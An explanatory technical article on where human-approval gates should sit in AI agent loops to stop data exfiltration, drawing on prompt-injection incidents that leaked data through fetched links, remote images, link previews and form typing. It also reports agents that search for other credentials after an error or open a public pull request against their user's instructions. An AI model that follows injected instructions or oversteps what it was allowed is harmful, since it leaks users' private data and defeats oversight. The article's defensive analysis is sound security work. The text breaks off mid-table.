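# Confirmation gates for AI agents: where human approval must sit to protect data and actions

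## What is a confirmation gate, and what is it meant to stop?

A confirmation gate is a point where the software around an AI agent holds an action until an approver answers yes or no. The approver is usually the user, who reads a short description of the pending action (the approval card) and clicks a button, but it can also be a model that allows or blocks each action in the user's place. Coding assistants have gates before running shell commands, email assistants before sending messages, and browser assistants before making purchases. The Model Context Protocol specification (2026), which sets a standard for connecting models to outside tools, recommends that a human always be able to deny the use of a tool, but it leaves the form of the question to each application.

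Vendors disagree about how often an agent should ask for approval. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* tells developers who connect tools through that protocol to keep approvals on for every operation, including reads. In August 2026, Anthropic instead made an automated check the default in its coding agent, Claude Code, on most subscription plans. Users had been approving 97% of the prompts they saw, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Under either policy, whether a pause protects anything depends a good deal on where it falls in the agent's work.

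### The agent loop

An agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop. The model only produces text, so it can't open a file or send an email itself. Instead, it writes a tool call, which is a structured request with a tool name and arguments. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, runs the call and returns the result.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call. If it replies with a tool call, the harness runs the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model replies with a final answer, which goes to the user.

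Claude Code works in much the same way. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes an agent that is told to fix some failing tests. It runs them, reads two files, edits one, runs the tests again and reports, which takes three rounds of tool calls and a closing message. Bigger tasks take dozens of calls, or possibly hundreds, according to Bolin. Each result stays in the prompt until the conversation ends or the harness condenses older material to save room, so the contents of a file the agent read at the start can end up in something it sends an hour later.

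A gate goes between the model's request and the harness's execution of it. At that point the tool call is only data, so a person can inspect its payload (the exact content it would send or change, including addresses and recipients) before it takes effect. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026), a proposal for running agents under operating-system-style controls, recommends treating a model's outputs as proposals that must pass fixed rules before anything runs. It adds that human approvals are no substitute for those rules.

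If the approver accepts the call, the harness runs it. Otherwise, the model receives a rejection message in place of the result, and according to Anthropic it then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. The new approach may be safer, or it may be another way to reach the same outcome, so a single refusal doesn't necessarily prevent that outcome.

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the software around models, describes two alternatives to pausing for approval before an action. The agent can act and then show a person the result before continuing, or it can run freely and stop only on a risk signal, such as sensitive data or an irreversible step. Review after the action works tolerably well for an edited file, since version control can restore the old one, but it can't undo an email that has already been sent.

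Many calls never reach an approver. Claude Code allows file reads and text searches without asking, and users can add standing permissions, such as "always allow", that let later actions skip approval too. The harness can also pause only the calls that pass through it. Bolin notes, about a related safeguard, that Codex confines its own shell tool to a sandbox but that tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. It seems safest to assume that outside tools also have to enforce their own confirmation gates until someone has checked each one.

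### Three dangers

A gate may be meant to stop an honest mistake, an action an outsider has induced, or an action the agent takes on its own against the user's wishes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* splits the last of these into overeager behaviour in pursuit of the user's goal and a misaligned model pursuing its own goal. It makes sense to treat these two together because in both cases the agent oversteps what the user allowed and no outsider is involved.

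An agent makes an honest mistake when it acts on a wrong belief, such as that a shared resource is a test copy or that somebody else's branch is its own. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent queried the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else.

Prompt injection is the danger that comes from an attacker, who hides instructions in untrusted content so that the agent follows them as if its user had given them. Untrusted content is any text or image the agent reads that an outsider could have written. The software developer Simon Willison named the attack after SQL injection, an older fault in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) traces the weakness to how models take in text. The user's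 request, the web page and the email all end up in one sequence of tokens, and models can't reliably judge an instruction's authority by where it came from.

Injected instructions don't have to look like instructions. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks now resemble social engineering, like the plausible messages that fool office workers. One such attack on ChatGPT, which outside researchers reported in 2025, worked half the time in testing. Filters for malicious text usually miss these attacks because catching them requires detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

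Models have become much harder to fool, some more than others. In July 2026, Anthropic commissioned tests from Trajectory Labs, with 72 scenarios run ten times each. Without a gate, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models and 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks were tuned against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so these figures probably understate how often attacks tuned against the newer models would succeed. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved (Fortune, 2025).

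An agent can also overstep with no outsider involved. Anthropic's log describes an agent that hit an authentication error and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other credentials it could use. IT Brief New Zealand describes a similar problem with an OpenAI model built for long tasks. The model found an improvement on a public training benchmark and was told to report it only in the company's Slack, but it opened a public pull request instead. It had followed the benchmark's public instructions for submissions over its user's instructions. OpenAI paused internal deployment of the model after incidents like this one and found, among other things, that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs.

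Anthropic argues that the defence is to block the action, whatever its cause. This is true of the mechanism, since a held tool call does no harm regardless of why the model wrote it. It is less true of the approver's job, which depends on the cause. To catch a mistake, the approver needs correct facts about the target that the agent got wrong. To catch overstepping, the approver must compare the action with what the user authorised. An injected action may look ordinary because someone designed it to.

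Willison also distinguishes accidents from attacks, and worries more about attacks. Willison argues that stopping 95% of attacks on a web application is a failing grade, because attackers will look for whatever gets through. No one is looking for gaps when the harm is accidental, so a gate that catches most accidents prevents most of the damage, but the same catch rate may do little against a persistent attacker.

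### The lethal trifecta

How much harm an injection can do depends on what else the agent can access. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. When an agent has all three, an attacker can plant an instruction that makes it collect private data and send it to the attacker. This is exfiltration, the egress of private data to someone who should not have it. Egress is any event by which data leaves the user's control.

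Each capability is fairly harmless, or at least containable, without the others. A hijacked agent with no access to private data has little to leak. An agent that reads only what its user wrote gives an attacker no way to inject instructions. If the agent can't send data out, a successful injection may still spoil its answer, but it can't leak the data. However, useful assistants tend to have all three capabilities, sometimes in a single tool. Willison's example is a GitHub connector that could read issues filed by strangers, read private code repositories, and create pull requests that carried private material out.

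The outgoing channel is broader than people tend to think. It includes sending an email, but also fetching a web address, because the request sends the address out before any content comes back. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that websites commonly log the addresses visitors request, so an address containing private text delivers that text to whoever runs the site. An image that loads in the background does the same, without the user seeing anything.

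Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent at most two of the trifecta's three properties within a session until models can reliably detect and refuse injections. An agent that needs all three must not run autonomously and requires human approval or another reliable check. In Meta's example, an email assistant reads a spam message containing instructions to forward the user's inbox. Letting the assistant send new mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has reviewed the draft, blocks the final step of the attack.

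Willison prefers to remove one of the three capabilities, usually the ability to send data out. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, released in June 2026, does roughly this by limiting outbound requests. A gate is weaker because the agent keeps all three capabilities and only needs permission to use one of them. Meta concedes that a gate fails if the user approves actions without checking them.

Gates are also meant to stop harms that the trifecta does not cover. An agent that reads nothing from outsiders can still delete the wrong job, and Meta lists agent mistakes among the threats its rule does not address.

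### A supplier, a price list and an email

For example, a user might ask an assistant to compare a supplier's web page with a private price list and email the supplier a reply. The assistant would do this in five steps.

| Step | What happens | Untrusted content comes in? | Egress? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The agent reads the private price list | No | No |
| 2 | The agent fetches the supplier's page | Yes | Yes: the address goes to the supplier's server |
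| 3 | The agent fetches a second address named on that page | Yes | Yes: the address goes to a server that the page's author chose |
| 4 | The assistant shows the user a draft that contains a remote image | Only a picture, on the user's screen | Yes: loading the image sends its address out |
| 5 | The agent sends the email | No | Yes: text, attachments and recipients |

This assumes that the user's own company wrote the price list, and it doesn't count the model's provider as an outsider. OpenAI uses terms from older security work for what the last two columns show. A source is a way to influence the system, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Steps 2 and 3 are each both a source and a sink.

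The risk depends on the order of the steps. Step 1 puts the price list into the prompt, and it stays there. Step 2 is egress, but if the user typed the supplier's address, the request carries nothing from the list, and the model has not yet read any text from the supplier's page. By step 3, the prompt contains both the supplier's text and the private prices, and the supplier can influence where the next request goes. From then on, all three parts of the trifecta are present at every outgoing step.

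Real products have leaked data at both steps 3 and 4. At step 3, Anthropic's fetch tool for Claude accepted only addresses that the user had entered, that a search had returned, or that were linked from pages it had already fetched. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, recounts how Ayush Paul used those links in 2026 to extract a user's name, home city and employer through the addresses Claude requested. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from accepting links from fetched pages. At step 4, Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval, and remote images in those messages could carry data out when the user opened them. The program displaying the message requested the images, so a gate on the agent's tool calls would not have caught the request.

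Most designers would put the gate at step 5, where any of the three dangers could appear. The agent might have picked the wrong contact from two with similar names. It might have quoted the company's maximum price because it followed hidden instructions on the supplier's page. Or it might have decided to accept a good offer and placed an order that nobody requested.

Whatever the gate and wherever it sits, there are four questions to put to it:

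1. Is it in the right place? By the time a gate at step 5 opens, three requests have already gone out.
2. Does it show the real payload? A card that reads "Reply to supplier" leaves out the recipients, the figures and the address of the image, which are the parts that could do harm.
3. Does the approval bind what runs? Binding means that an approval is valid only for the exact action approved. If the draft can still change after the click, the user has approved one email and the harness may send another.
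4. Does the approver notice? The card can be accurate and arrive in time, and the user may still click yes because the last forty were fine.

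## Where must the gate sit to stop data from leaving?

A gate constrains an effect only if it meets three conditions:

1. It comes before the effect.
2. It holds the action until the approver answers.
3. It lies on every path that leads to the effect.

If a gate fails any of these, the user still sees a card and clicks a button, but the data may leave whichever button they click. The price-list task had four egress events in its five steps, and most users would call only the last one "sending".

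The gate must sit before the commit point, which *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) defines as the point after which a tool can't take an action back by itself. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) draws the line in the same place, as the last point where a system can stop an action without having to compensate for it afterwards. Nobody can really compensate for a secret that a stranger has read. An email reaches its commit point when the tool hands it over for delivery. A fetch reaches it when the address goes out, so asking for approval after the page comes back is too late, even if the agent hasn't used the page yet.

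### A pause that doesn't hold

*HGC* (2026), a design for companies that switch between agent providers, requires the host software to decide whether to allow an action, deny it or wait, and a decision to wait does not permit sending. Common frameworks for building agents don't fully follow this rule.

Khan tested six agent frameworks. Five have a gate that can ask for approval before an action runs: LangGraph, its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK. The sixth, CrewAI, asks for feedback only after a tool has run. In each of the five, Khan put a gate and an action with a side effect in parallel branches of the same step. The gate paused only its own branch, so the other action ran before anyone had answered. A faster approver wouldn't have helped, because the framework finishes the whole step before anyone can reply.

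In the price-list task, this could happen if the model requested the email and another fetch in the same turn. The fetch would go out while the user was reading the card for the email.

Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph to find which actions the pause fails to stop. All 577 actions that ran in parallel with the gate in the same step took effect during the pause. None of the 363 actions that depended on the gate took effect, nor did any of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps. LangGraph's pause stops the run only at the end of the current step.

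This matters only when a model requests a gated action and another action together. On ten tasks that Khan wrote to give models the opportunity, GPT-4o did so 14% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 4%. When live models drove the unmodified frameworks, 215 of 1,200 runs leaked. On a more natural benchmark of customer-service conversations, models made their changes one at a time, so they didn't trigger the flaw. These are older models, and current ones may behave differently. However, Khan found that a prompt injection can reliably make models request the actions together, so the flaw's rarity in ordinary use isn't much protection against an attacker.

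One could object that a developer who wanted the second action held should have gated it too. Khan answers that LangGraph's documentation describes pausing "graph execution", which most readers would take to mean the whole run. The objection still has some force for egress, because it is a reason to give fetches their own gate. Khan's fix was a separate program outside the framework that checks every side effect before allowing it. In the tests, it blocked every violation and added about a millisecond per write, but its protection depends on every action passing through it.

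### Every path

Saltzer and Schroeder called this condition complete mediation in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975): "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They were writing about programs that read stored files on shared computers, but the principle also applies to agents if "access" includes any action that can send data out. They applied it to recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. They also wanted designers to be sceptical of schemes that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, as a standing permission does.

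Their principle of fail-safe defaults is to list what is allowed and refuse everything else. If someone forgets an entry on such a list, something harmless stops working and a user soon complains, whereas a missing entry on a list of forbidden actions lets data out, possibly without anyone noticing. A rule such as "ask before sending email" has the same weakness as a forbidden list, because it lets through whatever its author didn't think of.

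*ZeroGate* (2026) lists retries, alternate credentials, direct calls to a service's programming library, shell subprocesses and background workers as routes that a gate must cover. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) adds changes to code repositories, stored memory and work that one agent delegates to another. Its guarantee does not apply to any route that bypasses the gate.

Even careful designers miscount the paths a gate must cover. *Governed MCP* (2026), which builds the checks into an operating system's kernel, first claimed that they covered all 123 paths. A later count found 59 paths, of which the checks covered 43, and the author withdrew the original claim. Ten of the other 16 only read metadata or touched no resources, but six were real gaps. *Who Holds the Pen?* (2026) counts a type of action as protected only if no other reachable path has the same effect and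 avoids the check. Only 110 of its 250 test obligations met this standard, and the other 140 had to rely on validation in isolation.

Closing the other exits may be easier than listing them all. *aiAuthZ* (2026) puts the agent on an internal network whose only way out is the gateway that checks its calls. In its strongest configuration, only the gateway holds passwords and keys, so a tool that bypasses the gateway has no credentials to use. Withholding credentials protects the user's accounts, but sending data to a stranger's server needs no password, so stopping leaks depends on the closed network. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) has a similar design for coding agents, in which a single broker program opens all network connections and rechecks the destination at every redirect.

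*ZeroGate* suggests testing a gate by trying to reach the destination directly with the agent's own credentials, then switching the gate off and checking whether anything can still send data. If something can, the system was probably never fully behind the gate.

Giving the agent a single exit doesn't cover traffic from programs that the agent doesn't run. The user's browser and mail program have their own internet connections and make requests in response to what the agent writes.

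### Gates at each step of the price-list task

The table below shows a gate placed before each of the five steps in turn. This assumes that the steps run one at a time and that the gate blocks the step after it until a person approves.

| Gate placed before | Egress that has already happened | What a "no" still prevents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Step 1: reading the price list | None | The private prices entering the prompt |
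| Step 2: fetching the supplier's page | None | The request to the supplier's server, and the agent reading the page |
| Step 3: fetching the second address | Step 2 | A request to a server that the page's author chose |
| Step 4: showing the draft | Steps 2 and 3 | The image request, if the gate controls the program that shows the draft |
| Step 5: sending the email | Steps 2, 3 and 4 | The email |

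The gate usually sits before "send", but data can leave up to three times before that point. The number is lower if the supplier's page contains no second address or the user's program doesn't load remote images. If an injection has already sent the prices out at step 3, a user who notices something odd in the email and clicks no is too late to protect them.

A gate at step 1 controls access, which limits what later requests can carry. But if the user refuses, the task ends, because the agent has nothing to compare with the supplier's page. A gate at step 2 usually catches little, because the user typed the address. The most useful gate against exfiltration is at step 3, where all three parts of the trifecta are first present.

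Step 4 is hard to gate because the harness may have no tool call to hold for approval. The agent is only showing its user some text, as it does at the end of every run of the agent loop. A gate at this step therefore has to be in the program that displays the draft.

The gate at step 5 is still worth having because it can catch a wrong recipient or an unauthorised order, which every earlier gate would miss.

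### Egress without a send button

Image loading, as at step 4, is the best-known way for data to leave before anyone presses a button. *Notion AI*, a report by the security company PromptArmor, describes how this happened with the assistant in the note-taking service Notion. The assistant's edit was saved and the user's browser requested an image before the user could answer the approval question. The question was reasonable and concerned the right address, but it came after the commit point. Notion had a fix in production on 7 January 2026.

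Microsoft's Copilot Cowork had a gate on sending email and Teams messages, but PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* explained in May 2026 that the gate made an exception for messages to the user. The agent could therefore send the user a message without approval, and when the user opened it, loading its images sent requests to an outsider. The exception presumably seemed safe because the message itself went only to the user.

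Link previews work much the same way, except that the messaging service often makes the request. *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, from Johann Rehberger's security blog Embrace The Red, quotes Slack's documentation as saying that Slack crawls a link when it spots one and then shows a preview. If an agent replies in a chat app, the request can go out as soon as the reply arrives. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* found that OpenClaw, an agent used through chat apps, was exposed to this in its default Telegram setup. A setting turns the previews off. Since at least August 2024, Slack has offered a similar option to apps that post messages (Willison, 2024).

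A gate has to hold name lookups as well as the requests that follow them. Before a program can connect to a website, it normally has to ask a name server for the site's numerical address. That query contains the site's name and may reach a server run by the domain's owner. If the name includes private data, that data has already left, even if the gate then refuses the connection.

Any web page can send text to its server as the user types, as search boxes do when they offer suggestions. OpenAI's Operator, an early browser agent, often asked for confirmation before submitting a form but hardly ever before typing. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Operator* shows the agent typing private data into a page that sent each change to its server, so the data left without Operator ever reaching the submission step where it would have asked. Willison (2025) reported the case in February, and the demonstration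 had stopped working by the time Rehberger published it. Placing the gate at submission is still an easy mistake to make, because developers naturally assume that a form sends nothing until the user clicks the submit button.

Saved drafts raise the same problem more slowly. Rehberger points out that some modern apps have no update button and save changes as they happen. Everyone with access to a shared document may therefore be able to see a draft well before anyone decides to send it. Whether this counts as egress depends on who those people are, so the harness would need to check the document's sharing settings as well as the text the agent is trying to add.

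All of these events can happen without a tool call named something like "send", so a designer who checks the agent's tool list for dangerous tools will miss most of them.

### Gating the capability instead of the tool

Tallam calls one version of this problem approval evasion. Suppose a company requires approval before an agent emails anyone outside the company. The agent adds an outside participant to a meeting, and the calendar system sends that person an invitation with the meeting details. The details leave the company without approval because the agent didn't use the email tool. This can happen without an attacker, since adding someone to a meeting is an ordinary way to tell them about it.

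Tallam attaches the gate to a capability, which here means permission to produce a certain kind of effect. The rule then requires approval before any action that needs permission to transmit outside the organisation. Emailing someone outside and inviting an outside participant both need this capability, so both stop for approval. The same rule covers a file-sharing tool added later, as long as someone labels the tool correctly.

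That last condition is the difficult one. Labels can't be assigned to tools alone, because the same calendar tool sends nothing outside when all the participants are colleagues. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that manage servers, makes the related point that a command to change how many copies of a service are running becomes dangerous when the number is zero. The system has to check the arguments of each call to determine which capabilities the call needs.

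A label based on arguments can also be wrong. If it were based only on recipients, it would have classed Copilot Cowork's messages as internal. To label them correctly, the system would have had to detect the remote images and account for the user's mail program loading them.

Still, a capability gate seems clearly better than one tied to a tool's name. When a capability gate fails, correcting a label fixes every rule that uses it, whereas a gate on named tools needs a new rule for each new route. Tallam's evidence is limited, though. The architecture's test implementation covers the core of the policy engine, and Tallam leaves an evaluation with live agents for future work.

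OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes something close to a capability gate, a check called Safe Url that looks for cases where information the assistant learned in a conversation would be sent to a third party. When it finds one, it either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to try another way. The check covers navigation and bookmarks in the company's Atlas browser, and searches and navigation in Deep Research. Few people would think of a bookmark as a way to send data, which is a good reason to start from the effect when deciding where to place a gate.

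### Controls in the prompt and on the network

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) compared network controls with simply telling the agent not to leak anything. The researchers, who work at eBay, built an agent on qwen2.5:7b, a small open model, and put a secret in its prompt. The user always asked for a summary of a web page, and the page contained instructions to send the secret to the researchers' server. They measured whether a request reached that server, whatever the agent wrote in its answer.

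The attack runs covered 16 combinations of where the instructions were on the page, whether the agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and whether the secret was to leave whole or in pieces, with 30 runs of each. The agent contacted the server in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88%, and in none of the 120 control runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the final answer looked normal, so a gate on the answer would have missed nearly all of them.

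The team then took one combination that had succeeded every time and added defences, again with 30 runs each.

| Defence | Agent tried to send | Data left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 67% | 67% |
| Markers around outside content | 100% | 100% |
| Rules and markers together | 57% | 57% |
| List of allowed domains | 100% | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious addresses and redirects | 83% | 0% |

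In the row for allowed domains, the agent tried to send the secret in every run, so the injection worked as well as it did with no defence, but the domain restriction blocked the requests.

The zeros deserve some caution. The researchers chose a destination clearly not on the allowed list, so this result follows almost directly from the set-up. The address filter blocks paths containing certain words, including one in the study's own format for exfiltration requests, so it might do worse against a server whose address avoids those words. The study covered only ordinary web requests and didn't test name lookups.

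The percentages for the prompt-layer defences probably don't apply to current models. Lan and colleagues describe their set-up as favourable to the attacker, with a minimal system prompt and the secret in plain view. They suggest that more capable models might do worse because they follow instructions better. The July 2026 tests of Anthropic's latest models, in which attacks almost never succeeded, are evidence against this. A better model changes how often the agent tries to send data out, but the result of each attempt still depends on whether something outside the model stops the request.

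### Too many questions

One objection to gating every egress event is that it would require far too many approvals. The price-list task would need four to produce one email. Lan and colleagues argue that approving every network request "does not scale", because it removes much of the benefit of having an agent. They add that users typically can't tell whether a request described as a connection check is legitimate. OpenAI similarly argues that frequent warnings can train people to click through without thinking.

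Someone who reviews requests one by one can also miss a secret sent in pieces, because a few harmless-looking characters in a web address would give them little reason to refuse. In Lan and colleagues' study, the first request contained any part of the secret in only 26% of runs when it was sent in pieces, compared with 97% when it was sent whole. The exact figures are doubtful, because the study reports a lower rate for the first three requests than for the first one alone, which is impossible under its own definition.

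This is a strong argument against asking a person about every egress event, but not against controlling every event, since a control can also allow or refuse without asking. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, for example, agents can read freely within their own areas, disruptive actions in production wait for a person's approval, and the software refuses to scale a service down to zero. The system also limits outgoing traffic to named domains.

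Some kinds of egress are worth blocking outright because users lose little. PromptArmor advised Notion to stop automatically loading images from outside sites in anything its AI writes. Link previews on an agent's messages can also be turned off, since the links still work without them.

Domain lists block much more, but data can still leave through a poorly chosen entry. Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* collects several such failures. The email assistant Superhuman allowed images from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms, which store whatever a request sends them. Claude Cowork allowed Anthropic's own API, where an attacker could also have an account. Salesforce's list included an expired domain, which researchers registered. The first two domains belonged to reputable companies, but the data still ended up in an attacker's account. A list is therefore safest when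 it includes only services where outsiders can't receive data.

A system can also refuse actions based on what the agent has already read. In one of Tallam's examples, once the agent reads a confidential document, it cannot send data outside for the rest of the session. The system then doesn't have to ask the user, but this rule would also block the reply in the price-list task, where the user wants the agent to read private prices and then write to a supplier. Tallam allows the system to ask the user in such cases instead.

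OpenAI's Lockdown Mode goes furthest. It limits browsing to cached pages, so no live requests leave the company's network, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* reports that users lose agent mode, deep research and image retrieval. OpenAI says some risk of exfiltration may remain, for example through apps the user has enabled. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* adds that injected text in a cached page or an uploaded file can still distort the answer. Lockdown Mode is a reasonable trade for someone who handles very sensitive material, but it turns off the features most people use agents for.

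A milder combination would probably be enough for the price-list task. Blocking remote images removes the egress at step 4. The address at step 2 came from the user, so the harness can let that request through. At step 3, it can refuse the address from the supplier's page or ask the user about it. The user then answers one or two questions instead of four. If the harness asks at step 3, it does so before any request goes to an address that an outsider chose.

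## What does consent before a fetch protect?

At a gate before a fetch, the user can read the address, because the harness already has it, but must decide before anyone on their side has seen the page that will come back.

A fetch sends an address to a server, then adds the returned page to the prompt. Consent before the fetch can protect the outgoing data, because the user can inspect it before it is sent, but it can't make the returned page safe.

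### The outgoing flow

A fetch can send private data in the address itself, because only the first part has to name a server and the rest can hold whatever the sender puts there. If a hijacked agent has written the user's maximum price into an address, a user who reads the address before the fetch can refuse it and keep the price private.

For this to work, the card has to show the whole address. A card that shows only the site's name leaves out the part that carries data. Few people will read an address that runs to several lines of symbols. Anthropic's fetch tool rejects addresses over 250 characters, according to its developer documentation, *Web fetch tool*. Even a short address can hide private text, because software can encode it, and ordinary links are also full of letters and digits that mean nothing to a reader. A user who refused every such link would lose many harmless pages.

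The site's name can also mislead, because letters from different alphabets can look identical. An older edition of Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* gives the example of Amazon's domain spelled with a Cyrillic "а", which is a different domain. Nobody can see the difference, so the harness has to flag names that mix alphabets.

A server can also answer a request by redirecting it to another address, which most programs follow automatically. OpenAI gives this as one reason a list of trusted sites isn't enough, since a link to a trusted domain can forward the agent somewhere else. Unless the agent is logged in to the first site, a redirect usually can't add private data that the original request didn't carry, because the server has only what it received. But a redirect can pass the data in the request on to someone the user has never heard of. When a developer gives Docker's fetch tool a list of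 domains, the tool checks every redirect target against it. A human approval gate needs an equivalent check, so it should either ask again about the new address or stop the fetch.

### The incoming flow

A user approves a fetch without knowing what the page contains, though they may know something about the site. The site's reputation is a weak guide because many reputable sites publish text from strangers, such as reviews, comments and bug reports.

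Users who open a page themselves before the agent fetches it may not see what the agent will see, because a server can often tell an agent's request from a browser's and answer them differently. Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, describes Ayush Paul's site, which extracted personal details from Claude. The site showed its instructions only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude's fetcher, so a user who checked it in a browser wouldn't have seen them.

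The harness could instead hold the page after it arrives and let the user read it before the model does. This checks the incoming content, but only after the fetch, and it removes most of the benefit of having an agent read pages.

OpenAI's link check is meant to stop an agent from quietly leaking user data through an address. OpenAI states that the check doesn't guarantee that a page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions. A person asked to approve the same address has no better information about the page.

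### From step 2 to step 3

In the price-list task, approval at step 2 is reasonable because the user typed the address, and the address contains nothing from the price list.

That approval does not cover step 3, where the agent asks to fetch the second address. When the user gave it, the agent had not yet read the second address, which was still on the supplier's server. By step 3, all three parts of the trifecta are present, so the request could send out private prices at an outsider's prompting, even though its approval card may look almost the same as the earlier one.

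A harness that treats the user's first approval as permission for all of the task's browsing therefore stops protecting the user just when they start to need it. Permission for the supplier's whole site has the same fault to a lesser degree, because a supplier who wants to learn a customer's maximum price can get it from the logs of its own server.

It seems safest to treat approval of a fetch as consent to send one address to one server. Anything the agent tries after reading the page needs its own decision, from a person or a rule.

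### Asking every time: Zed

Until August 2025, the built-in agent in Zed, a code editor, could use its fetch tool without asking for confirmation. *Require confirmation for fetch tool* (Irwin, 2025) added the confirmation after an outside report. Irwin's reasoning covered only outgoing data. The concern was that an injection could trick the agent into sending a request containing data from the conversation, such as private code or API keys (the passwords that programs use). Irwin wrote that the easiest prevention was to make the user look at the address first.

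Irwin's change added eight lines of code and removed three. The tool now passes the full address to an authorisation step, and the task that makes the request waits for the answer before it connects. If the user refuses, the tool sends nothing. The change added no separate question for redirects, so the user approved only the address the model supplied, even if the server then redirected the request elsewhere.

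Requiring consent before each fetch lets the user see every address, including any the agent composed. This works only if the user reads them, and a research task that covers thirty pages produces thirty approval requests.

Zed has since given users ways to reduce the number of confirmation prompts. It added rules for each tool in February 2026, according to Zed's *Releases* (2026). Under Zed's *Tool Permissions*, fetching still needs confirmation by default, but users can choose on the confirmation card to always allow the tool or, in some cases, every address that matches a pattern. Zed's sample settings allow addresses matching "github.com". A pattern like this matches anywhere in the address unless the user anchors it to the start, so it could also allow an address on another server that contains "github.com".

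A second control limits that mistake. Since version 1.14, Zed's sandbox has by default blocked the fetch tool from reaching any host (the named server in an address) that the user hasn't allowed. Zed's *Sandboxing* explains that users can allow a host for one action, for the rest of the conversation or permanently. Zed's reason for moving away from constant approvals is that they are tedious and give up some of the automation that agents provide.

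Allowing a host limits who can receive data, whereas approving an address under the August 2025 rule let the user check what was about to be sent. A user who has allowed both the fetch tool and the supplier's host will see no card at step 3 if the second address is on that host, whatever the address contains.

### Known addresses: OpenAI

OpenAI's rule, described in January 2026, prompts the user far less often. The company runs a crawler that records addresses it finds on the public web, much as a search engine does, with no access to users' conversations or accounts. Before an agent automatically loads a page or an image, the system checks whether the crawler has recorded that exact address. If so, the agent loads it. Otherwise, the system either tells the agent to try another website or warns the user that the link is unverified and may include information from the conversation. The warning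 shows the address and lets the user copy or open it.

The idea is that a crawler without access to a conversation is unlikely to have recorded an address containing that conversation's secrets. OpenAI says a public address is "much less likely" to contain the user's private data. The check matches the whole address, so an agent can't add private text to a trusted site's redirecting link and still pass.

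*OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes how the rule developed and discusses OpenAI's technical paper on it. Rehberger reported the underlying leak to OpenAI in early 2023. OpenAI added a first version of the check that December, but Rehberger found ways around it, and the macOS and iOS apps lacked it. Stronger checks followed around August 2025. Rehberger calls the current design a significant improvement but worries that not every developer at OpenAI will know to apply it, which is again the problem of covering every path.

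Rehberger also understands that an address the user types counts as safe for that chat. If so, the address at step 2 of the price-list task would go through without asking the user for approval.

The rule still seems to be in force, since OpenAI's help page for Lockdown Mode lists protections against data exfiltration through URLs among the safeguards the mode builds on. According to the same page, Lockdown Mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, so users can't assume that it covers every OpenAI product.

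### Supplied addresses: Anthropic

Anthropic released its fetch tool to developers in September 2025 with a different restriction. Claude can fetch an address only if it has already appeared in the conversation, whether in a user's message, the result of a tool that the developer runs, or an earlier search or fetch. The system around the model enforces this without anyone having to notice or click anything, so if a hijacked Claude composes an address with private data in it, the fetch returns an error.

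Willison (2025), in *Claude API*, thought the ban on web addresses the model composes itself gave the most protection, because common exfiltration attacks rely on them. He was less happy about accepting every address in a user message. Many applications paste outside text into that message, and the tool then treats an outsider's address as if the user had supplied it. Even a careful user can cause the same problem by pasting a supplier's email into the chat.

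Links on fetched pages were a bigger weakness. A page's author can write as many links as they like, generate new ones for each visit and watch which ones the agent follows. Paul's site got the user's details this way, without Claude composing an address. By mid-July 2026, Anthropic had closed this route in its chat app.

Developers seem to have kept the looser rule. The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* still lists earlier fetch results as a permitted source of addresses. It also warns developers to use the tool only in trusted environments or with data that isn't sensitive. For those who need more protection, it suggests turning the tool off, restricting it to certain domains or limiting the number of fetches, which is unlimited by default.

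The table shows how each rule would treat the two fetches in the price-list task.

| Rule | Step 2: address the user typed | Step 3: address from the supplier's page |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zed, August 2025 | Asks | Asks |
| Zed since 1.14, with the tool and the supplier's host allowed | Fetches | Fetches if it is on the same host, otherwise asks |
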